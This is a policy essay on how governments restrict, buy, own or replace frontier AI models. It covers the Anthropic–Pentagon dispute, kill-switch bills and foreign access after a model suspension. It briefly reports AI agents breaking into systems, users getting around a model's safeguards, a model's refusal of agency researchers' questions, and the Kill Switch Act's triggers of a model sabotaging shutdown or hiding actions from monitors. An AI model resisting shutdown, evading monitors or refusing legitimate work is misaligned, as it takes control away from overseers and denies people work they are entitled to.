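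A short emergency order with a fixed end date, followed by a hearing before a judge, would preserve most of the state's ability to act quickly. The Center for American Progress proposes a similar temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts, and a chance for Congress to overrule the president.

### The September accord

On 29 September, after a summer in which several companies' AI agents had broken into other people's systems, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised to have internal controls on their models in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, have a team make sure the controls work, and use outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety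 Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they also promised oversight by their boards.

Officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December to set the dates given in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place, and an independent committee of its board should aim to have met to review compliance.

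None of these milestones concerns access, so a company could meet them all and still sell any model to anyone at any price, or refuse to sell it. The accord addresses the danger that a company loses control of its own model, while the June letters addressed the danger of the wrong person using it. An unfavorable audit might lead a board to postpone a release, but that would still be the company's decision. The accord also leaves the secret framework and the export powers in place, so the government keeps its hold on releases.

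### Bills that would let the state halt a model

Several members of Congress want to replace this improvisation with a statutory power, and Anthropic says it does too. In its statement on the June shutdown, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

The Frontier Act, introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, comes closest to a general power. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". Lutnick would have struggled to justify the Fable letter under that test with the evidence now public, since a small model could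 do what Fable had done. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate had its own draft in September, and that negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models, a legal duty of care for AI companies, and a clause overriding the states' AI laws.

The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, is about models that escape control. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains how it would work. The act would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and bring their operator at least $500 million a year. The operator would have to be able to block users, reduce a model's computing power, disable particular abilities or shut it down. The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after certain incidents. These include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, a model hiding its actions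 from monitors, and unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials would normally begin with the milder steps.

A customer who tricks a model into finding software flaws doesn't obviously fit any of these triggers, so the Act would have been little use to Lutnick in June. The export powers would still be the only quick way to stop that kind of misuse.

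Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) puts the fine for disobeying an emergency order at up to $20 million a day. That is about fifteen times the daily revenue of a company that barely meets the threshold. But Anthropic took in roughly $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so it could afford to disobey for a while if it thought the order was wrong. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety, though this worry applies to nearly any safety law, including many that work well.

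On 16 September, Republican senator John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to quickly advance a bill requiring every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have an emergency switch, controlled by the company rather than the government. A single objection can block such a request, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected because the wording might cover search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). That month, Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

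All these powers work only if the developer can still withdraw its model, so a state could use them to cut off access to Fable but not to an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3.

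## The state as customer and as part-owner

Export powers let a government stop a developer from selling to other people. When the government is the customer, the developer may want to limit what it does with the model. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, fought over such limits in two courts, which reached opposite results.

### What the Department had bought

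American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the US defence department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the department cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and that in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

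Anthropic's ordinary usage policy forbids many things that soldiers and spies do, so the Department received a looser one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other things. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a human decision.

These two limits were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Once Claude Gov is running on the Department's systems, the company can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. The Department therefore controlled its Claude almost as fully as someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, though it needed Anthropic for the next version.

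They also allowed a great deal of military use. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for AI tools. The Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

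Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them on different grounds. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run a weapon by itself, given the harm a mistake would cause. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, officials can buy Americans' location records from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. A team of analysts might study a few hundred people this way, while a model could assemble a profile of everyone in a city, and each step might still be lawful.

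Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that the Department needed Claude, which was hard to reconcile with treating it as too dangerous to buy.

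Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

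Anthropic received its formal designation as a supply-chain risk on 4 March. That same morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that "we are very close here". Michael had called the company an unacceptable national security threat in the memo he wrote two days earlier.

The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies cut off Claude within days, but by April the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, according to news reports that the court cited. More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. The company, which was suing over the loss, estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The measures do not seem to have deterred investors, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, a record according to Adevărul.

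### What each law can make a company do

The Department's simplest power is to buy from someone else, which requires no special statute. Anthropic never claimed a right to the Department's business. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, as saying that the Department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command.

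A supply-chain designation goes further because it also affects what other companies may buy. If a contractor building an intelligence system for the Department chooses Claude, the designation can keep Claude out of that system. The Department used a 2010 statute covering sensitive national security systems and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Neither lets the Department force a company to sell anything or ban all commercial dealings with it. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the ban Hegseth had announced, so the boot maker may keep using Claude for its emails.

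The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before anyone else's. Officials could probably have used it to give the Department priority access to Anthropic's scarce computing power.

It is much less clear that the Act could have removed the two limits. Its regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic's terms for the Department had always contained the limits. The Department could reply that this would let companies escape the Act by writing their objections into their standard contracts. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude for autonomous weapons would be harder still, because the regulations also let a supplier reject orders for things it doesn't supply. Hegseth never carried out the threat,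 so the courts did not have to decide. The Biden administration had used another part of the Act in 2023 to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests, which gave it information about models but no right to use them.

The export controls the government used in June limit whom Anthropic may serve, and would not have given the Department a less restricted Claude.

### Two courts and two statutes

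Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because the two designations rested on different laws. Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

The 2010 statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering secret attacks, such as malicious code, and not an open argument about contract terms. In a four-page memo, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war or leave back doors in it. The government later accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, but Lin found that this distrust was mainly a response to the company's public criticism.

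The judge concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had not given it a chance to respond first. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress, as the statute requires, which milder measures he had considered. Her ruling did not require the Department to buy Claude. Michael had called her earlier order "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

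The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court weighed a financial loss to one company against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

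Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that FASCSA covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should mean something hostile because it ends a list of hostile acts. The majority held that the Act requires no malice, so it was enough that Anthropic could constrain what the Department does with Claude through the way it trains the model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and thought the Act did require malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

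Steptoe reports that, as evidence that the Department's worry was reasonable, the majority also relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on the government's claim that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. Lin examined what seem to be the same two incidents and found little cause for concern. The researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude but did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection. These incidents are weak evidence of danger, but a model's refusal to follow an instruction in combat could cost lives, and the appeals court asked only whether the Department's concern was reasonable.

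The two courts can both be right about the statutes, which use different words, but their findings about why Hegseth acted conflict. Lin found retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between the company's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of arrogance, "corporate virtue-signaling" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". That looks a lot like anger at what Anthropic had said, though he was plainly angry about the contract as well.

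In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worries about the consequences of the D.C. Circuit's reading. It asks whether a cloud company becomes a supply-chain risk by saying it will cut off a government customer that doesn't pay. Such a company can disrupt a military system, and if malice doesn't matter, it is hard to say why the Act would not apply, except that officials might choose not to use it.

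The designation under the 2010 statute remains blocked for now, but the FASCSA designation is still in force, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. The Department can direct contractors to remove Claude from the work they do for it, but they have no duty to do so until a contracting officer tells them in writing, according to Mondaq.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit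 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of Hegseth's order. It agreed to let the Department use its models for all lawful purposes, but it also published "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance and against using its models to direct autonomous weapons. These sound like Anthropic's two limits, but the contract applied the weapons limit only where law or Department policy already required human control, so the limit would change if the Department changed its policy. After public criticism, OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

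OpenAI's arrangement was stronger in another respect. OpenAI planned to run its models only in the cloud, behind safeguards that it operates itself, with cleared OpenAI staff involved. Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in an internal memo, but a developer that runs its own filters can at least block a request. Anthropic had insisted on firmer wording, but it had given up the ability to enforce that wording by blocking requests to Claude Gov.

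Google reportedly signed similar terms in April. The terms allowed any lawful government purpose and contained language against the same two uses, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration proposed terms for civilian agencies that would leave developers with less control over how their models are used. Vendors would have to license their models for any lawful government purpose, and a model could not refuse a task because of its vendor's policies. A health agency could presumably use such a clause to demand the biology answers that Fable withholds from the public. That might well be sensible for a disease laboratory, but it would be harder to defend for an office that doesn't need such answers, since safeguards also protect against a careless employee or a stolen password.

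Developers may accept clauses like this because federal business is valuable, and some have already sold their models to agencies at nominal prices to win it. A small developer with few other customers is less able to refuse than Anthropic was.

### Who should set the limits

The Department's side makes a democratic argument. Voters choose the president, and Congress funds and oversees the armed forces, but nobody elected Amodei. A company that makes bombers doesn't choose their targets. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects that a military can't plan properly if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

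Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If missiles are a few minutes away, a general can't wait for Anthropic to answer the phone. This is a strong objection to case-by-case permission, but a weaker one to fixed limits, because the two sides could agree on the exceptions in advance. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

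Anthropic's best argument about autonomous weapons is that a developer knows how its model fails. An aircraft maker can likewise warn against flying above a certain height without taking control of the air force. But the Department can run its own tests, and the argument no longer applies once the model becomes reliable. Anthropic has less claim to expertise about surveillance. It may know better than most people what Claude can infer from a set of records, but how much surveillance Americans should accept is a political question.

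Still, a company does not need special expertise to refuse work it thinks is wrong. The phrase "all lawful uses" also gives less protection than it seems to, because the Department largely writes the rules on autonomous weapons that it promises to obey. The main rule is its own directive, which calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and a secretary can rewrite it.

Congress would be the best body to set such limits, because a statute would bind the Department whichever model it used. Anthropic's terms applied only to Claude, and the Department had a replacement lined up the same day, so the refusal did little to hinder it. Until Congress acts, it seems better to let developers refuse and the Department buy elsewhere. Excluding a company from other firms' contracts because it refused is much harder to justify.

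### Income, votes and vetoes

A government could also try to influence a developer by owning part of it. People who talk about a public "stake" often fail to distinguish three rights that a shareholder may or may not have. A right to income gives the shareholder a share of the profits, or of the gain when the owner sells. A right to vote lets the shareholder help choose the directors. A veto lets the shareholder block particular decisions, whatever the other shareholders want.

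In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 9.9% in Intel, the chipmaker, which gave it a financial interest but little formal control. The stake cost $8.9 billion, which came from government funds that Intel had already been awarded or promised. The government got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. If Intel's shares double, the public gains several billion dollars, but the stake gives officials no right to decide what Intel makes or who may buy its products. Officials can still press the company informally, and it may have good reason to listen.

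The American government's arrangement with US Steel is nearly the reverse. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, the government received a "golden share", which carries special rights but no claim on the profits. US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer production abroad or, in some circumstances, close a plant. That September the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after officials objected.

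A golden share in an AI developer could require the developer to get the government's consent before publishing a model's weights, selling itself to foreigners or offering a dangerous model to the public. The government would then hold by agreement a power it took in June through a doubtful reading of export law. But a golden share would not have settled the dispute over Claude Gov, because a veto can only stop a company from doing something, and Hegseth wanted Anthropic to do something it had refused to do.

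Several people proposed public stakes in AI companies in 2026. OpenAI reportedly had the idea of giving the government 5%, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a plan for public ownership, and President Trump has said he "might" take stakes. None of this is law. If a developer is worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $50 billion, or roughly $150 for each American. At OpenAI, such a stake would give the government little control, because the company's non-profit foundation appoints its directors and an ordinary 5% holding would not let the government choose even one of them.

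Supporters of government stakes in AI companies want the public to share in profits that might otherwise go to a few investors. A stake does this more reliably than a promise to give away future windfalls, because the government holds the shares before anyone knows how rich the company will be. Opponents, including the free-market critic Adam Thierer, do not want the state to own shares in AI companies.

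The government regulates these companies as well as buying from them, so owning shares in them would create a conflict of interest. If it owned 5% of a developer worth $1 trillion, and suspending the developer's newest model to protect the public cut the share price by 10%, the government would lose $5 billion. It would also have a reason to prefer that developer's products to a rival's. Anthropic would have had more cause for concern in February if the government had owned part of the Department's new supplier. Holding the shares in an independent fund would reduce this problem but probably not remove it.

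The government could go further and buy a majority of the votes in a company, or take it over completely. President Truman tried something like a takeover in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Even if Congress did authorise a takeover, the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation, and investors valued Anthropic at well over a trillion dollars when it listed its shares.

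The table shows what each form of ownership would let the state decide.

| Form of ownership | Release | Customers | Use | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stake, like Intel | No | No | No | No |
| Golden share, like US Steel | Can block a release if the agreement says so | Can block sales if the agreement says so | Can forbid uses if the agreement says so | Usually no |
| Majority of votes | Yes, through the directors | Yes, through the directors | Yes, through the directors | Yes, within duties to other shareholders |
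| Complete ownership | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A state can sometimes get these powers more cheaply through a contract. In July 2025 the Department bought a stake in MP Materials, which mines rare-earth metals. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price and agreed to ensure that all the magnets from a new factory would be sold. The Department's control over the price came from the guarantee, which it could have offered without owning any shares. A government that wants a less restricted model could likewise pay a willing developer to build one.

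### One national project or several

Some people think the state should go beyond owning shares and bring frontier AI into a single national project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to match and then far surpass human experts within a few years, and to be decisive in war. If that is right, a start-up is the wrong place to keep them. Its security can't stop a determined foreign intelligence service, and its chief executive would hold a kind of power that democracies normally put under a chain of command overseen by courts and a legislature.

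Aschenbrenner also thought that the United States would need its whole lead over China so that it could slow down when a system looked unsafe. Several companies racing each other could waste that lead. He thought the companies would probably join voluntarily, under arrangements like those between the Pentagon and aircraft makers such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin. He did not expect the government to seize the laboratories and put civil servants in charge.

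Forethought, a research organisation, replied later in 2024 with *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) The paper accepted that a merger would end the race among American developers, but pointed out that merging might alarm China into racing harder. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project would have fewer places to defend and more money to defend them, but would be a more attractive target.

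If three developers each have an independent 10% chance of losing their weights to a foreign state in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 27%. Merging them into a single project would lower the risk of theft if the project's fame raised its own risk to 20%, but would slightly increase it if its fame raised that risk to 30%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The early history of nuclear weapons is not very encouraging, since the American project was a secret state monopoly and the Soviet Union still obtained its designs.

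Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. When there are several developers, each has rivals that can expose its mistakes, offer customers an alternative and build systems good enough to counter its own. A single project removes those checks just as the technology makes whoever controls it stronger. Its leaders could use the best AI in the country against domestic opponents, and no one outside the project would have anything comparable. Forethought therefore thinks one project would probably be worse than several. Aschenbrenner relies on the constitution to restrain the people in charge, but Forethought doubts that courts and legislatures would keep up with them.

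The dispute over Claude Gov offers evidence for both sides. Competition between developers did little to preserve Anthropic's limits, because the Department could turn to OpenAI the same evening. That should discourage anyone who hopes that several companies will restrain the military. But the public learned what the Department had asked for because a private company could refuse, publish its reasons and sue. A manager of a national project with the same doubts about surveillance could have resigned, but might not have been allowed to say why if the work was secret.

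A single project would also have to decide what to do about ordinary customers. Nuclear technology had hardly any when it was a state monopoly, but millions of people already use Claude and ChatGPT at work. The project could keep only its most dangerous models and leave the rest to private companies, though it would then have to decide each year which models were dangerous enough to keep.

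## Buyers outside the United States

A French bank that uses Claude has no vote on American policy and would get nothing from an American public stake in Anthropic. It can't copy the model or keep using it if Washington tells Anthropic to stop providing it. Nearly every government and company outside the United States and China is in the same position. National Law Review reports that those two countries control roughly 90% of the computing power used to develop frontier AI and, by one count, produce all fifty of the top-ranked models.

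*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) distinguishes a government-ordered cutoff from ordinary supplier risk. A company can often see a supplier's bankruptcy coming, and it can sue a supplier that breaks a contract. When a government orders the supplier to stop, the customer may get no warning and usually has no legal claim. The government can also restore access selectively and ask for something in return. A cutoff can deprive a country of a tool for defending its hospitals while attackers go on using open-weight models and fraudulent accounts.

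### Eighteen days without Fable

When the US government barred foreigners from Fable and Mythos on 12 June 2026, some businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. Buying through another company did not help, because the order applied to Anthropic, and customers of every cloud platform lost the models at the same time. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, warns that hosting data and computing in France would not stop Washington from switching off an American service either.

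The direct damage was probably modest. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few companies can have depended on it heavily, and they still had Anthropic's older models. Fable returned on 1 July. Foreign users of Mythos had to wait longer. In July, National Law Review still described it as limited to approved American institutions. A similar order against a model that banks had used for a year would be much more serious.

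The council thought the suspension might mark a change from AI as a commodity to AI as a scarce resource controlled by a few actors. That seems right only for the newest models. In the same month, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which anyone could download.

### What foreign governments asked for

Foreign buyers had been asking for Mythos since April, when Anthropic gave it to about fifty mostly American organisations. According to Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*, banks, regulators and governments elsewhere sought access or briefings on the flaws the model had found. A briefing is a smaller request than access, because a bank that knows which of its programs has a flaw can repair it without using the model.

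The White House opposed a wider release of Mythos that spring. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that officials feared misuse and worried that Anthropic had too few computers to serve more customers without slowing service to federal agencies such as the National Security Agency. A foreign bank seeking access was therefore competing with those agencies for computing capacity.

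On 17 June, while both models were switched off, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the G7 leaders and several AI executives at Evian. National Law Review quotes his warning that Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight, which he thought would hurt both American AI companies and the economies that rely on them. SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reports that he welcomed Washington's recognition that such models could be dangerous, but called its response "strictly nationalist". He asked for governments' security agencies to cooperate, and promised more money for French AI in case that failed. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) adds that the talks covered the possibility of supplying the models through "trusted partners".

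Macron said he had pleaded forcefully with the Americans. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that the leaders did not discuss the directive itself and that the meeting was inconclusive.

### Who has access, and on what terms

Several allied governments and institutions have since received models that the public can't use, or had already received them before the suspension.

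| Developer | Announced in 2026 | Recipients | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 June | Japan's government, NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and organisations in more than 15 countries | Finding and repairing flaws in critical systems |
| OpenAI | 23 September | Ukraine's government | Defending civilian infrastructure |
| OpenAI | 17 November | NATO's communications agency | Authorised defensive security work |

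The countries on Anthropic's list included India, South Korea, Canada, Australia and much of western Europe. An organisation's access does not always extend to its country's government. In South Korea, for instance, the named recipients were companies such as Samsung. Japan's government did receive access, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*, which quotes the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, as saying Japan was "very grateful". Anthropic made these grants ten days before the suspension.

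OpenAI also works with ENISA and with national cybersecurity agencies in France, Germany and Poland, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. It is less certain which models they have. OpenAI describes NATO's models as "advanced", while Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, calls them "most advanced". Neither description shows that NATO has GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards lowered.

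OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. At the list prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, that many tokens would cost $1.5 million if all were input and $9 million if all were output. NATO may well pay less. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services in the United States and abroad (OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). The head of NATO's agency said that learning how many tokens the agency uses would help it compare suppliers, so the alliance does not seem to regard OpenAI as its only choice.

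OpenAI offers Ukraine access only for the cyber defence of civilian infrastructure. A team repairing a power company's software qualifies, but a military unit planning to break into a Russian network presumably doesn't. OpenAI can withdraw access if a recipient breaks such a condition. It can't promise continued access, because the Commerce Department could order OpenAI to stop providing it.

### Negotiating for access

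Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states ask Washington for published criteria, consultation before any restriction, exemptions for allies, and remedies if access stops. This approach costs little money, but these states may have to give up some independence. The United Arab Emirates, for example, obtained a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus by accepting American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

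A promise of this kind is weakest in an emergency. If Washington promised Germany ninety days' notice before cutting off a model, American officials would surely want an exception for urgent threats. They regarded the bypass of Fable's safeguards as such a threat, so the exception would cover the case Germany was worried about.

Satellite navigation is a discouraging precedent. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, so Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance. Dependent states have some leverage, since the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that print advanced chips, and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. But withholding the machines would hurt the Netherlands too, and threatening to do so would be a disproportionate response to a few weeks without Fable.

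### Running open-weight models

A state can also download a model and run it on computers within its borders. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that computers for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A single installation can cost much less. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for its open-weight Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Woodward and Rogoyski price a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 per chip, so 64 chips would cost roughly $2–3 million. A ministry would need many more chips to serve all its staff.

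No foreign government can switch off that copy, but it will usually be some months behind the best closed models. The lag matters little for sorting security alerts, but more for finding flaws before a well-equipped attacker does. The ministry also has to supply its own safeguards and people who can tell whether the model is working properly.

The supply of new open models is also subject to political pressure. In July 2026, two coalitions objected to limits that Washington was reportedly considering on Chinese open-weight models. One represented 179 founders and member companies, and the other included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. Woodward and Rogoyski advise buyers to store the weights themselves, because a government can close a download site or a hosting service as easily as it can close access to Fable. They also recommend using at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different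 countries, and keeping a regularly tested open-weight model as a fallback.

### Building a national model

A national model might mean either a frontier model or an adaptation of somebody else's. Adapting a model to a local language costs less than $10 million, while Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of $1–3 billion for each leading model by late 2027, on top of the chips, power stations and researchers. They conclude that no state except the United States and China is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. Even in Britain, which is richer than most countries, the Isambard-AI supercomputer draws only about 5 megawatts, compared with 130 to 180 for a frontier training cluster.

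The French council disagrees about what to do. It thinks Europe must develop its own frontier models, because relying on American or Chinese ones leaves it exposed when Washington withholds something like Mythos. But Europe may not be able to afford frontier models. A determined state can build something like last year's model, since the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. That may be worthwhile for training researchers and keeping options open, but a state that only wants a fallback can download a similar model for free.

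Many existing "sovereign" models depend on foreign technology. Singapore's SEA-LION and the Emirates' K2 Think are both built on Alibaba's Qwen. Others are built on American models, and almost all rely on Nvidia chips. National Law Review points out that the Biden administration's rule on closed models' weights also covered models trained abroad in facilities built around American AI chips. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule but, as of July 2026, had not formally removed it. If officials enforced it again, a large closed model trained in Paris on Nvidia chips could need an American licence before its owner sent it to Berlin.

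### Pooling with allies

Several countries can share the cost. The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and to start four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced processors. But even five gigafactories would have fewer processors than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has about 550,000. Europe would import the chips, and industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much there as in the United States.

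The members would also have to agree on who uses the computers. If each government insists on a share for its own universities and companies, none may have enough for a frontier training run. The French council also worries that American companies may take much of the capacity. Pooling still seems the only realistic way for middle-sized democracies to get near the frontier. At the G7, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, urged democracies to make sure they also produce the world's second most capable AI.

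Most buyers would probably do best with negotiated access to the newest models and a stored open-weight model for when that access fails. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a poor country almost certainly gets more protection from spending on patches and passwords than from training a model, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings.

### How widely people use Chinese models

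Most of the good open-weight fallbacks are Chinese. According to National Law Review, Chinese models processed roughly 61% of tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace in mid-2026. By then, Qwen had passed a billion downloads and was the base for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. RUSI reports that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

The OpenRouter figure is good evidence that developers who can switch easily often choose Chinese models, but it doesn't measure China's share of the world market. It leaves out people who use the ChatGPT app, companies that buy directly from Anthropic, and anyone who runs a downloaded copy of a model, including the governments that most want independence. It also includes American customers, and it counts a model as Chinese even when it runs on an American company's computers.

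Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. In mid-2025, open models on OpenRouter cost on average about an eighth as much per token as closed ones. If that were still true and all the non-Chinese models were closed, the Chinese models' 61% of tokens would account for only about 16% of spending. A count of tokens on one marketplace could not establish the claim by CEPA, a Washington think tank, that China now has the larger share of the global AI market.

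### What Beijing controls

China can also restrict access to its models, though it does so differently. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in China has had to register its algorithms and pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion. The rule is mainly about what Chinese users can read. It doesn't apply to services that people in mainland China can't use, and it hasn't stopped Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing weights for users elsewhere.

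Beijing has been more protective of people and companies. In early 2025 officials reportedly told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that its Chinese founders had moved to Singapore, complied with China's rules on export controls, technology transfers and overseas investment.

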